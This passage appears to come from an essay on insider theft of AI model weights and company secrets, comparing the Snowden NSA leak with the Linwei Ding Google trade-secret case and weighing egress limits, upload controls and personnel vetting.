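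Like Snowden, Ding collected documents for about a year while doing his normal job. But his documents were about computing systems, not model weights, and he sent them out over the internet, which Snowden could not do from a closed network. An egress limit designed for weights would not have stopped Ding, because even a gigabyte of documents would have taken only a little over two hours to send at one megabit per second.

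In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On August 20, the judge threw out the espionage counts. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government, Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported. The trade-secret convictions stand. On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding was appealing his conviction when the US government sanctioned his business network in October 2026, according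 to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

A weak attempt was enough to get the files out, so even simple controls on what employees upload to personal accounts are worth having.

### Objections to the comparison

The public knows about the Hawaii case because Snowden gave the files to journalists and then named himself. Someone who stole model weights to use or sell them would have good reason to keep the theft secret. A single case can show that a method is possible, but not how often insiders use it or which control would stop the most thefts.

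Administrators may not be the main danger either. Ding was an engineer, and so was the OpenAI employee the FBI arrested in October 2026 on a charge of hiding a recording device in a conference room (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, Associated Press). OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights. The charge is unproven, but no control on the weights would stop someone from bugging a meeting room.

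The NSA's network in 2012 was closed, whereas an AI company's staff generally work on machines connected to the internet. A company that relied on the Hawaii case would therefore probably overestimate the importance of removable media and underestimate that of uploads. The NSA also had no access then to the hardware that can now hide weights from the person running the server.

Redactions in the public record cover details of how the files reached Snowden's workstation, so a company cannot test its systems against the exact method.

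Better vetting might have kept Snowden out of Hawaii, but the technical weaknesses would still have been there for the next administrator to exploit. A later counterintelligence review found that his 2011 background reinvestigation was incomplete. According to the House committee, the investigators never verified his CIA employment or spoke to his supervisors there, and their only character references were his mother and his girlfriend.
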